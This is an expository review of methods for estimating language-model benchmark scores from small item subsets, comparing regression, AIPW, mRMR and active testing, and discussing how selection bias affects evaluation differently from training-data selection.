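The plain average over 50 random items missed the true score by 4.8 points. The blended tinyBenchmarks estimate, the best of the earlier methods, cut that error by 30%. A much simpler procedure cut it by 37%. It draws the items at random, looks up how the source models did on them, and fits a regression that predicts a model's full score from its results on the sample. Zhang and colleagues used ridge regression, which chooses the weights w to minimise

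$$\sum_{m} \Big(\bar{s}_m - w_0 - \sum_{i \in C} w_i\, s(m,i)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \in C} w_i^2$$

where s̄ₘ is the full score of source model m and s(m, i) is its result on item i. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a regression with about as many items as source models could fit the source scores perfectly by exploiting coincidences.

Drawing 10,000 random samples and keeping the one that predicted best cut the error by 42%, so the search added only five percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of items matters little and that most of the gain comes from learning how results on the sample relate to the full score.

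### When the new models are stronger

Evaluators often test a model because it may be better than its predecessors. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second trial with the weakest half of the models as source models and the top 30% as new ones. The table gives the average error in points for both trials.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
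|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample, regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 samples, regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor points, regression | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| tinyBenchmarks, blended | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

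The regression that had done so well was now almost three times as far off as the plain average. Quadrupling the number of items barely helped, so the error was systematic. A regression fitted only to weak models is fitted without any high scores, and the penalty pulls its predictions towards the average source model. Bowyer and colleagues saw a milder form of this even with similar models, when their regression rated the strongest models too low and the weakest too high.

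The split is harsh, since every new model outranks every source model and the models ranked between them are missing. But Bowyer and colleagues also tried drawing the source models from the bottom 70%. With subsets of 10% of the items, their best method still had an RMSE of 8.6 points, compared with 3.8 for the plain average.

### Why AIPW held up

Only augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) beat the plain average in both trials. It comes from the statistics of missing data, and here the missing data are the new model's results on the items it never answered.

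The evaluator draws n of the benchmark's N items at random and runs the new model on them. A ridge regression then learns to predict this model's result on an item from the source models' results on the same item. The items are the data points, so the regression learns from the new model's own answers. It then predicts a result for every item in the benchmark, including those the model did answer. The estimate is

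$$\hat{y} = \bar{s}_{C} + \frac{N-n}{N}\,\big(\bar{p}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{p}_{C}\big)$$

where s̄ with subscript C is the model's actual average on the sample, and the two p̄ terms are the average predictions for the unanswered items and for the sample.

Suppose a model solves 60% of 50 random items from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts an average of 60% on those items and 68% on the other 950, so the sample was probably harder than the rest. The other items make up 95% of the benchmark, so the correction is 0.95 × 8, or 7.6 points, which raises the estimate from 60% to 67.6%.

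The estimate uses the predictions only through the difference between their two averages. If every prediction were 20 points too low, both averages would drop by 20 points and the estimate would stay the same. If the source models' results were unrelated to the new model's, the difference would be close to zero and the estimate would be close to the plain average. So if the sample is random, the estimator is consistent, meaning its error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, however poor the regression.

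Good predictions reduce chance error, but they help less when the sample is a larger share of the benchmark. They cut the variance by a share of at most ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results, n is the sample size and N is the benchmark size. With ρ = 0.6, the typical error falls by up to about 19% if the sample is 5% of the benchmark, and by up to about 13% if it is half. Several of the benchmarks have fewer than 1,000 items, which is one reason AIPW's advantage nearly vanished with samples of 200.

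With stronger models and 50 items, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks, but by only 12.6% on average, compared with 30.4% for similar models. Zhang and colleagues traced the smaller gain to dissimilarity between models, which they measured by how often two models succeed and fail on the same items, beyond what chance would produce. Models with accuracies of 80% and 70% would agree on 62% of items by chance, so if they agree on 81%, they are halfway from chance to perfect agreement. For every method except the plain average, the error grew as the new model became less like the source models.

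Zhang and colleagues also write that the plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many items, even when the models are similar, but their averaged results don't quite support this. The plain average missed by 3.3 points with 100 random items, while the regression missed by 2.9 with only 50. The claim holds easily for stronger models, where the plain average missed by 3.1 points and AIPW by 4.0.

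Later work found a similar pattern with few items per task. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, predict scores by comparing models' written answers to similar questions. On 18 HELM tasks, their predictor had an average error of 0.137 with one item per task, compared with 0.292 for the plain average. With eight items, the plain average had the lower error, 0.092 against 0.109, and only an ensemble did better. On a second collection of tasks, their predictor still had a lower error than the plain average at eight items.

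### The mRMR selection rule

Bowyer and colleagues focus on new models that resemble the source models, as the checkpoints of one training run usually do. They show that for such models, a well-chosen subset does beat random items with a regression. They select the subset with minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), a standard way to choose the inputs of a prediction.

It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. An item's relevance is the mutual information between the source models' results on it and their full scores. An item that every model solves has a relevance of zero. The procedure begins with the most relevant item. At every later step it computes each remaining item's redundancy, which is its average mutual information with the items already in the subset C, and adds the item with the highest ratio:

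$$g(i) = \frac{I(X_i;\, Y)}{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} I(X_i;\, X_j)}$$

Here Xᵢ stands for the results on item i and Y for the full scores. In the invented matrix from the first section, items 2 and 3 have identical columns and share 0.72 bits of information, while items 2 and 4 share 0.32. Once item 2 is in the subset, item 3 would need more than twice the relevance of item 4 to be chosen next. Choosing by relevance alone gave worse predictions.

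For the second stage, they let the regression use pairs of items, since solving two particular items together may say more about a model than the two results would separately. A 5% subset of a benchmark with 1,172 items has 59 items and 1,711 pairs, far too many to weigh one by one with 30 source models. Kernel ridge regression gets around this by comparing models instead:

$$\hat{y}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, (\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{x}_m + 1)^2$$

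The vector **x** holds the new model's results on the subset, and **x**ₘ holds those of source model m. With right-or-wrong scoring, their dot product is the number of subset items that both models solved. Squaring it accounts for pairs of items, and the regression still learns only one weight αₘ per source model. Higher powers did worse, probably because they fit noise.

Bowyer and colleagues tested this on 13 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, using results that Zhang and colleagues had processed. They chose source models whose scores covered the whole range. With 30 source models and subsets of 5%, mRMR with the quadratic regression had the lowest RMSE and the highest Kendall's tau. It also picked mostly the same items when the source models changed, and ran far faster than the clustering methods. Fitting the quadratic regression to the subsets chosen by anchor points and tinyBenchmarks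 also improved those methods.

The table gives exact figures for 10% subsets of the seven leaderboard benchmarks. In the two right-hand columns, the source models come from the weakest half and the new models from the top 30%.

| Method | RMSE, similar models | Tau, similar models | RMSE, stronger models | Tau, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, quadratic regression | 1.9 | 0.84 | 11.4 | 0.51 |
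| mRMR, linear regression | 2.2 | 0.82 | 12.2 | 0.39 |
| Best of 10,000 samples, quadratic regression | 2.3 | 0.80 | 11.2 | 0.60 |
| tinyBenchmarks, blended | 2.4 | 0.80 | 4.3 | 0.73 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 0.74 | 11.7 | 0.69 |
| Random sample, plain average | 3.5 | 0.77 | 3.8 | 0.76 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 0.77 | 3.6 | 0.77 |

On similar models, both the choice of items and the quadratic regression helped, so Zhang and colleagues were too quick to discount selection. On stronger models, their warning holds for mRMR too. A tau of 0.51 means about a quarter of model pairs were in the wrong order, twice as many as with a plain average over random items.

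Short tests lost less accuracy on an unfamiliar family of models than on models of unfamiliar ability. When Bowyer and colleagues left out one developer's models and tested only on those, the RMSE of mRMR hardly changed. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the fixed subset that Balkır and colleagues chose using three developers' models ranked models from three other developers in nearly reverse order on one benchmark.

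### Representative items and items that rank

Bowyer and colleagues also found that two clustering-based methods, Anchor points and tinyBenchmarks, picked items whose spread of difficulty resembled that of the full benchmark. mRMR picked mostly items of medium difficulty, which best distinguish models of average ability.

The subset that ranks familiar models best can therefore be unrepresentative of the benchmark, which matters when a new model breaks the usual pattern. In an invented benchmark with 400 easy, 300 medium and 300 hard items, two models each solve 98% of the easy items and 80% of the medium ones, but one solves 10% of the hard items and the other 40%. Their full scores are 66.2% and 75.2%. Both score 80% on a subset of medium items, so a regression on those scores would predict the same full score for each. A random sample of 50 items would contain about 15 hard ones, and the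 better model would solve four or five more of them on average. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets for models much stronger or weaker than the source models, which may pass or fail every item.

Even for familiar models, the most informative items can change with the scoring rule. Programming benchmarks often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Bowyer and colleagues chose subsets from single-attempt results and used them to predict scores for up to 64 attempts. With subsets of 10% and 15%, anchor points combined with a regression did best. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem half the time is almost certain to solve it within 64 attempts, while a 2% chance rises to 73%. The harder problem therefore becomes one of the informative items, and a subset with a broad spread of difficulty is more likely to include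 it. Subsets with a broad spread also gave the smallest errors when there were too few source models for mRMR to identify the informative items.

### What a correct ranking can hide

Developers also use benchmarks to find a model's weaknesses and decide what training data to add. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores and Rankings*, tested whether short tests reveal the same weaknesses as full benchmarks. They took eight multilingual benchmarks with 40 to 42 models each, and grouped the items by the ability they test, using a shared list of 35 labels. For each model, they compared its three weakest groups on the full benchmark with the three that the short test identified.

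The ranking of models on a random 10% of the items had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from the full test, but the short test found only 41% of the weakest groups. A version of tinyBenchmarks had the highest correlation, 0.96, and found 63% of them.

Small groups explain much of this. If a group has 20 items in a benchmark of 1,000, a 10% random sample contains two of them on average and none in about 12% of samples. With two items, the group's score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This has little effect on the overall score, because the group makes up only 2% of the benchmark.

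Liu and colleagues propose a method that reserves at least one item for every group and gives small groups more than their proportional share of the rest. Within each group, it clusters items by the source models' results. It predicts each unanswered item from a similar answered one, adjusting for how results on the two items differ among source models that resemble the new model. At a 10% budget, the method found 72% of the weakest groups, but its ranking correlation was about 0.02 below the best. Moving from proportional to equal shares at a 5% budget raised the number of weak groups found from 62% to 70%, but also raised the average error of the overall score from 1.9 to 2.2 points. The best way to divide a fixed number of items among groups therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants an accurate overall score or wants to find weaknesses.

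The advantage shrank but persisted when Liu and colleagues used older models as sources and the ten newest as test cases. They ran no significance tests, and some groups are so small that even the full benchmark may misidentify the weakest. The labels came from an automatic tagger, which agreed with a human annotator on 87.5% of items of familiar kinds.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, skip whole benchmarks. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation. Scores on five benchmarks predicted a model's other published scores with a median error of 3.9 points. When they predicted scores for 27 newly released models using only data from before each release, the median error was 4.8 points. Predicted scores put 92.1% of pairs of models in the right order, allowing a five-point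 margin on the true scores. They say a predictable benchmark is still worth having, since running it can show where a model fails and whether it has seen the test data before.

### Confidence in a ranking

A single rank-agreement score can depend heavily on chance. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev describe how to put confidence intervals on it. They select whole datasets rather than items, using descriptions such as a dataset's size and statistical features. The procedure runs many trials, each on a random subset of the available datasets and models. In each trial, every selection strategy picks a given number of datasets, ranks the models on them, and is scored on agreement with the full ranking. The bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on many random resamples, then gives an interval for each strategy's average agreement.

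For time-series classification, the best strategy reached a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with five of the 112 datasets in the pool, and several strategies beat random choice. For recommender systems, with 30 datasets, the gains over random choice were small and mostly statistically insignificant. Without intervals, an evaluator could easily have mistaken those small gains for evidence of a better method. Bowyer and colleagues' intervals are useful in the same way. In their trial on stronger models, AIPW scored slightly better than the plain average on every measure, but the intervals always overlapped.

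To judge whether model A is better than model B, the evaluator needs an interval for the difference between their scores, not for average agreement. If both scores are plain averages over the same random items, the evaluator can compute this interval directly. In the earlier example, where A alone solves 9% of the benchmark and B alone 6%, a sample of 100 items gives a 95% interval for A's lead of about −5 to +11 points. Excluding zero takes around 640 items. If the lead were one point and the models still disagreed on 15% of the items, it would take about 5,800. Scores predicted by regression need more care, because this calculation covers only chance error, and the regression's main error for stronger models was systematic.

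### Random sample, chosen subset or full set

A random sample is the safest short test when the new model may be stronger than any model in the score matrix, or when no matrix exists. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, also finds that random sampling can remain competitive when new models differ a lot from old ones. Every model should answer the same items. If source results are available, AIPW can improve the estimate without further runs of the new model, provided the items are a random sample.

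The evaluator still has to decide how many items to draw. *MINCE* (2026) describes a way to choose that number using complete results from only seven models. A simulation draws many random subsets at each candidate size, records the largest gap between subset score and full score, and stops where more items no longer shrink that gap by much. On MMLU and GSM8K, results from three models led to about the same test size as results from seven. This stopping rule doesn't guarantee that the remaining error is smaller than the differences between the models one wants to compare, so that is worth checking separately.

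A chosen subset makes sense for repeated tests of similar models, such as checkpoints or small variations on one design, when someone has already run at least 30 or so source models that cover the range of scores. On the leaderboard benchmarks, a plain average would need roughly 27% of the items to match the error that mRMR reached with 10%. If the evaluator had to run the 30 source models from scratch, the items saved would make up for those extra runs only after about 175 new models. The evaluator should choose the subset using older models and test it on the newest ones before relying on it, as Liu and colleagues did. Once new models score near the top of the source models' range, the evaluator should go back to random items and rebuild the matrix.

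The full set is the right choice when the result is the end product, as in a published comparison, or when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. Ling and colleagues note that separating models close in ability may take almost the whole benchmark. The full set is also the right choice for reporting results on small groups of items, unless the subset is designed to include enough items from each group. Liu and colleagues advise against replacing full or human evaluation with a short test in high-stakes settings, which surely include the tests of dangerous skills mentioned earlier.

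## Why can the same selection help training and spoil a test?

Suppose a test has 80 tidy items, with clear wording and correct spelling, and 20 messy ones that read like hurried messages from real users. Model A solves 90% of the tidy items and 40% of the messy ones. Model B solves 85% of the tidy items and 80% of the messy ones. The table shows the expected scores for four ways of running the test.

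| Way of running the test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 items | 80% | 84% |
| Tidy items only | 90% | 85% |
| Ten of each kind, plain average | 65% | 82.5% |
| Ten of each kind, weighted 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% | 84% |

B leads by four points on the full test, but A leads by five on the tidy items alone. Repeating the tidy test would not help, because it accurately measures performance on tidy items and would produce the same wrong ranking every time. A developer who drops messy pages from a training corpus takes a different kind of risk. The model may learn less about messy text, but it may learn more from the replacement pages.

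Drawing ten items of each kind also gives the wrong mix, since messy items make up half of the test instead of a fifth. But the evaluator can correct for this, because each tidy item had a known one in eight chance of selection and each messy item one in two. Inverse-probability weighting counts each result in proportion to one divided by its chance, so a tidy item stands for eight items and a messy one for two. This is the same as weighting the average scores of the two groups by 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted score is right on average, though a single sample of 20 items still has a standard error of about 7.5 points for A and 8.7 for B.

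No weight can repair the tidy-only test, because the messy items had no chance of selection and there is no result to multiply. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives a formula for the damage:

$$\Delta_{\text{full}} = (1 - W)\,\Delta_{\text{kept}} + W\,\Delta_{\text{removed}}$$

W is the share of items that the rule removed, and each Δ is model A's lead over model B on that part of the test. In the example, 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−40) gives −4. An evaluator who has run only the tidy items knows W and the five-point lead, and can calculate that the order flips if B leads by more than 20 points on the messy items. The evaluator has to run some of the messy items to find out whether B leads by that much.

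Li checked this on WN18RR, a benchmark in which models predict missing links between word senses in the dictionary database WordNet. WN18RR leaves out 71,094 of the 112,199 word senses in a broader version. Li trained models on the broader version and ranked them with and without the missing senses among the candidate answers. One of the 15 pairs of models changed order. That reversal disappeared under a second common scoring rule, and also when Li reweighted the added senses to match the original ones in number of links. Removing nearly two thirds of the senses left most of the ranking intact, but nobody could have known that from the remaining senses alone.

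### Weights for examples chosen one at a time

Fixed weights are enough when the evaluator sets every chance in advance. In active learning, the algorithm picks one example at a time, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, worked out the right weights for this case. Let N be the number of examples in the pool, M the number chosen, ℓₘ the model's loss on the m-th chosen example, and qₘ the probability with which the algorithm picked it from those still left. The usual practice is to take the plain average of the losses. If the algorithm prefers hard examples, that average comes out too high. The simplest correction, which they call PURE, is

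$$\hat{R}_{\text{PURE}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left( \frac{1}{N q_m} + \frac{M - m}{N} \right) \ell_m$$

It is right on average but has an odd side effect. If the algorithm draws 20 of 100 examples purely at random, the first one counts 1.19 times and the last 0.81 times, although it favoured neither. A second version, LURE, removes this quirk:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\, \ell_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \left( \frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1 \right) \frac{N - M}{N - m}$$

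Here uₘ = 1/(N − m + 1) is the chance of drawing each remaining example at draw m if the choice is purely random. If the algorithm chooses this way, qₘ equals uₘ and every weight is 1. Suppose instead that it draws 20 of the 100 items in the tidy-and-messy test and is twice as likely to pick each messy item as each tidy one. At the first draw, a messy item gets a weight of 0.68 and a tidy one 1.16. The weights move towards 1 as the sample approaches the whole pool, which needs no correction.

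Both estimators need every remaining example to have some chance of being selected next. If the algorithm ignores a group altogether, the estimate omits that group's share of the total loss. In the running example, A makes 12 errors on the messy items and B makes 4. If those items have no chance of selection, LURE estimates A's error rate as 8% instead of 20% and B's as 12% instead of 16%, so A still wrongly appears better. Top-k selection gives some examples no chance of being selected. For any rule that always takes the highest score, Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random with some small probability and following the rule the rest of the time.

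Selecting test examples with unequal probabilities and then weighting them can estimate a model's average loss more accurately than random sampling. If the chance of picking an example is proportional to its loss, then weighting each loss by the inverse of that chance gives the same value for every example, so a single draw gives the exact average. Nobody knows the losses before running the test, but a reasonable guess at them captures some of the benefit.

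### Spending test labels where the model probably fails

Kossen and colleagues built active testing on that idea. The evaluator has a trained model f and a pool of test inputs without labels, and can pay for only a few labels. A second model, the surrogate, estimates how likely each possible answer y is for each input x. The evaluator then draws inputs with probability proportional to the loss that the surrogate expects:

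$$q(i) \propto \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x_i)\; \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

When the score is accuracy, an input's chance of selection is proportional to the surrogate's probability that the model's answer is wrong. If the surrogate gives a 95% probability that the model got one image right and 60% for another, the second image is eight times as likely to be selected. The evaluator gets the label, records the loss, and applies the LURE weight at the end. Kossen and colleagues also gave every input a minimum chance of selection, so that a badly mistaken surrogate could not produce very large weights.

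For networks trained on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, it needed about half. The surrogate model used to choose test examples has to make different mistakes from the model being tested. In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST with only 250 training images, sampling by the network's own uncertainty did worse than random sampling because it rarely selected the errors the network made with high confidence. A random forest, a much simpler model, was the best surrogate in that experiment.

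Researchers have tried choosing test examples by mutual information, a score from active learning that favours examples whose labels would teach the model the most. This score avoids examples with inherently noisy labels, because more data cannot make those labels predictable. But noisy examples still add to a model's average loss, so a test has to count them, and mutual information worked less well than plain predictive uncertainty. This is direct experimental evidence that a good rule for choosing training examples can be a poor one for choosing test examples.

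*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained surrogate with a language model that sees a few labelled examples in its prompt. Across four text classification tasks, the median error was 32% lower than that of random sampling with the same number of labels, and a surrogate with 7 billion parameters was good enough to test a model with 70 billion. However, the method chooses items to suit one model. The weights keep the estimate unbiased for any other model run on the same items, but that model may fail on different items, so the gain in precision may vanish. For ranking fifty models, AIPW is the safer design, because it draws items at random and uses predictions only afterwards.

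### Why uncorrected selection can help a learner

Farquhar and colleagues then used the same weights in training. They first fitted a straight line to data that followed a curve, using points that the algorithm had picked for being unusual. These points pulled the unweighted line away from the best fit to the whole pool. Adding the weights brought the line close to that fit and lowered its error on new data.

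A neural network with about 80,000 parameters gave the opposite result. That is far fewer than a language model has, but plenty for learning from a few handwritten digits. The weights removed the bias from the loss estimate as intended, yet the network trained with them had slightly higher test loss and slightly lower accuracy. In the other settings tested, with different images and a different type of network, the weights made no difference or did slight harm.

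Farquhar and colleagues explain this with a second bias. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. An algorithm that picks hard examples makes the training loss too high. In the digits experiment the two errors were of similar size and partly cancelled, so removing one left little to offset the other. The straight line hardly overfitted, so it had little error of the first kind to offset the error from selection.

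In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation on networks that prefer few layers when data are scarce and therefore overfit less. If cancellation were the reason, the weights should help these networks. On the regression datasets they tried, the weights made practically no difference to the error on new data.

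They offer a different account, based on variance. A model's expected squared error is the square of its bias plus its variance, which measures how much the model would change with a different training sample. Weights remove bias, but they add variance because a few examples with large weights come to dominate. In their view, overfitting is an effect of variance, which always adds to the error and so cannot cancel a bias. A straight line can be fitted with little data, so the extra variance hardly matters there. However, they are inconsistent about their premise, writing in the introduction that selection bias outweighs overfitting in these networks and in the results that the opposite is true for the datasets shown. The variance account seems more plausible, but neither group ran an experiment that settles it. Both agree that flexible networks gain nothing from the correction.

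Kossen and colleagues consider selection bias much worse in testing because the model is fixed at test time. There is no overfitting for the bias to offset, so the bias directly affects the reported score.

### When a subset trains better than everything

Biased selection can do more than avoid harm. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Theory of Data Selection Under Weak Supervision*, studied a developer who has many unlabelled examples and a rough surrogate that predicts their labels better than chance. The developer picks a subset, buys the labels and trains on it. In their scheme for two-class problems, the chance of picking an example is proportional to

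$$\big[\,p\,(1 - p)\,\big]^{\alpha}$$

where p is the surrogate's probability for one of the two classes. A positive α favours examples the surrogate is unsure about, and a negative α favours easy ones.

They tested this on 34,345 images from a driving dataset. Good selection gave a lower test error than training on the full sample, even with as little as 40% of the data. Training without corrective weights generally did as well as training with them or better. A surrogate model trained on 1,472 images worked about as well as one trained on ten times as many, so the surrogate's quality hardly mattered.

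Weighting can cancel the benefit of a good selection, as an invented example shows. A developer wants to estimate the slope of a straight line through the origin from noisy measurements. Half the pool has x = 1 and half has x = 3. The variance of the estimated slope is the noise variance divided by the sum of the squared x values. A random sample of 100 points, split evenly, has a sum of 50 × 1 + 50 × 9 = 500. If the developer instead takes 90 points with x = 3 and ten with x = 1, the sum is 820 and the standard error falls by 22%. Inverse-probability weights restore the original mix by giving each x = 1 point a weight of 5 and each x = 3 point a weight of 5/9. The variance then equals that of the random sample, so the gain is lost.

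The result of Farquhar and colleagues for straight lines doesn't contradict this, because their data followed a curve. When no line fits everywhere, the best line depends on which points get the most emphasis, so an unrepresentative sample gives the wrong one. The slope example assumes that the same line holds across the whole pool. Part of the theory of Kolossov and colleagues also assumes that the selected data and the full data have the same best-fitting model. An evaluator can't rely on such an assumption, because a few well-placed items don't reveal the average score over a benchmark unless there are trustworthy source models to fill in the rest.

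Their theory also covers cases where training on a subset beats training on the full sample. More data never hurts if the examples have the best weights. But ordinary training weights every example equally, which may not be best, so discarding some examples can help as a crude way of changing the weights.

### Easy and hard examples

Whether a developer should prefer easy or hard examples depends on how accurate the labels are and how much data there is. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, analysed a simple classifier whose training labels come from an imperfect source. In their simulations, keeping only the hard examples worked better than keeping everything when data were plentiful and the labels accurate, but training on everything was best when data were scarce or the labels poor. If the developer must discard a fixed share of the data and the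 labels are poor, their theory implies that it is better to keep the easy examples, provided that whoever judges difficulty is reliable.

In an ImageNet experiment to check the prediction, one model labelled images for another to learn from. Keeping the easy examples worked better when the labelling model had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had trained on all 1.2 million.

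The same pattern appears in published results on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. One language model solved 50.2% of the problems after further training on 114,000 worked solutions and 56.7% after training on 1,000 carefully chosen ones. On the hardest problems, models mostly did better with larger training sets, solving 28.4% after 1,000 examples and 64.9% after a million. These figures come from different projects whose examples differed in source as well as number, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it.

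As the calculation of item information showed, an item that a strong model will almost certainly solve gives little information about that model's ability. Evaluators still need easy items, because they count towards the score and removing them lowers each model's result by a different amount. Evaluators can save effort by running only a few of them and weighting each one to represent many.

Benchmark builders often remove easy items, because a test on which every model scores above 90% leaves little room to see improvement. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied how this affects model rankings. Its filter trains many simple classifiers on the internal representations of one strong model and removes the items that most of the classifiers get right. On MNLI, where a model has to decide whether one sentence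 follows from another, most of the 18 models tested scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives about 33%. The ranking changed with the choice of filtering model, and nearly every model fell several places when the filter used its own base model.

Li shows why a model can't gain from helping to filter. Suppose a panel of models votes on each item, and the builder keeps only items that fewer than half of them solve. One member's vote matters only when the other votes leave an item at the threshold. In those cases, the item stays if the member fails it and is removed if the member solves it, so voting can only lower the member's score. In simulations with real results on MMLU questions, voting lowered a member's score by 6.5 points on average with eight voters and by about one point with 64.

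The effect on whole rankings is smaller. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, dropped questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly, and people then reviewed the rest. Li compared the order of 75 models on the remaining questions with their order on all the original ones. Of 2,775 pairs, 261 changed places, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets of the same size. Most of the 261 pairs involved models close to guessing on the remaining questions. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on them, 7 of 595 pairs changed places, which is no more than random subsets produce. A test of hard items can therefore still rank strong models reasonably well, but it gives little information about weak ones and is unfair to the models whose answers were used to choose the items.

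### Mislabelled examples

Selecting hard examples tends to pick up mislabelled ones, so a developer choosing training data can check labels as well as difficulty. Dohmatob and colleagues trained models over several rounds on labels the models had predicted themselves. Accuracy fell each round when they used every example, but held steady when they kept only hard examples whose labels passed a check. Such a check may throw out some correct examples, but this does little harm as long as similar ones remain.

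When a test item has the wrong label, a right answer counts as an error. Weighting can't fix this, because it only corrects for each item's chance of selection. Active testing is especially vulnerable because it favors items with a high expected loss. On one sentiment dataset, Berrada and colleagues found that active testing failed for their largest model and traced the failure to wrong labels. Of the 136 items with the highest loss for that model, 67% were mislabeled.

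The other third of those 136 items had correct labels, and the model had got them badly wrong. Deleting all 136 automatically, as one would in training, would have removed some of that model's worst real errors without doing the same for other models. Someone has to check the labels by hand, or at least without using the models under test. Filters for difficulty have a related problem. Phang and colleagues found that the stronger their filtering model was, the more the surviving items were ones whose labels human annotators had disagreed on.

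### Rare examples

In training, a rare example can be more useful than a common one. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives a theory of why. An algorithm has memorised a training example's label if the trained model predicts that label but probably wouldn't have without the example in the training set. Many kinds of data have a long tail of unusual cases that each appear only a few times but together make up a large part of the data. A model can't work out a general rule from one or two examples, so it does best to memorise them and apply them to similar cases later. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) supports this with experiments on several standard benchmarks, in which memorising training examples significantly improved accuracy on new ones.

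Rare examples are also the easiest for filters to remove by mistake. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, points out that a mislabelled example looks statistically the same during training as a useful example of a rare group. A developer who uses a model to remove the most unusual examples will therefore remove some of both kinds.

Selecting images by difficulty has a similar effect. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), pruning ImageNet with any scoring method except random choice made class sizes more unequal, whether the easy or the hard images were removed. To counter this, the paper guaranteed each class at least half the images it would have had under equal cuts. *DRoP* (2024) reports that methods for pruning training data often widen the accuracy gap between classes while average accuracy stays high. Its own method sets a quota for each class based on the model's errors,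 then prunes at random within the class. Of the methods compared, it gave the best balance between average and worst-class accuracy.

An evaluator needs rare items in their natural proportion for the overall score, and in larger numbers to measure the rare group itself. Weights make both possible. In the earlier example, a group has 20 items in a benchmark of 1,000, and a random sample of 100 catches about two of them. The evaluator can instead run all 20 and 80 random others, then weight the two averages 0.02 and 0.98. The group's score is then exact, and the standard error of the overall score grows by only about a tenth. A developer who raises the share of rare text in a training corpus, as Spokes does, has no reason to undo the change afterwards with weights.

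Applying the same filter to the training and test data would hide the harm it does. Suppose a rare group makes up 20 of a test's 1,000 items, and pruning the training data lowers a model's accuracy on that group from 80% to 30%. The overall score drops by one point, which is easy to overlook, but anyone who examines the group can still find the problem. If the filter also removes those 20 items from the test, the score doesn't drop at all.

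## Which methods carry over from one job to the other?

Developers and evaluators both use clustering and fit regressions to past results. It is less clear whether a score designed for training text works for choosing good test items, or whether a measure from testing works for choosing good training text. Researchers have tried both, but only a few times.

### Training scores applied to test items

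In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues compared their own method with two scores from training research, perplexity and the gradient-norm score GraNd.

They took results for five benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. As in metabench, they dropped weak models and items whose results hardly varied. They used each method to pick between 50 and 500 items, then fitted a curve to predict a model's full score from its average on those items. This way, a method wasn't penalized merely because its items were harder than average. The table gives the RMSE in points for subsets of 500 items.

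| Benchmark | Random sample | Perplexity | GraNd | metabench | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| ARC | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| HellaSwag | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| WinoGrande | 0.99 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| MMLU | 1.17 | 6.78 | 6.85 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

On MMLU, subsets chosen by the two training scores had almost six times the error of a random sample. The error of the perplexity subset at first rose as items were added, from 8.0 points with 50 items to 10.5 with 150, while that of the random sample fell from 3.5 to 2.1. Chance error would have shrunk with more items, so the chosen items probably measured something different from the benchmark as a whole. Wang and colleagues don't examine which items these were. One possible cause is that MMLU's 57 subjects differ in wording, so the highest-scoring items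 come mostly from a few subjects, and results on those reveal little about the others.

On HellaSwag, both training scores did slightly better than the random sample at 500 items, but their leads of 0.05 and 0.09 points are too small to mean much. The random sample's own error rose by 0.04 points between 450 and 500 items, which can only be noise. With 50 items, both scores did worse than the random sample on all five benchmarks.

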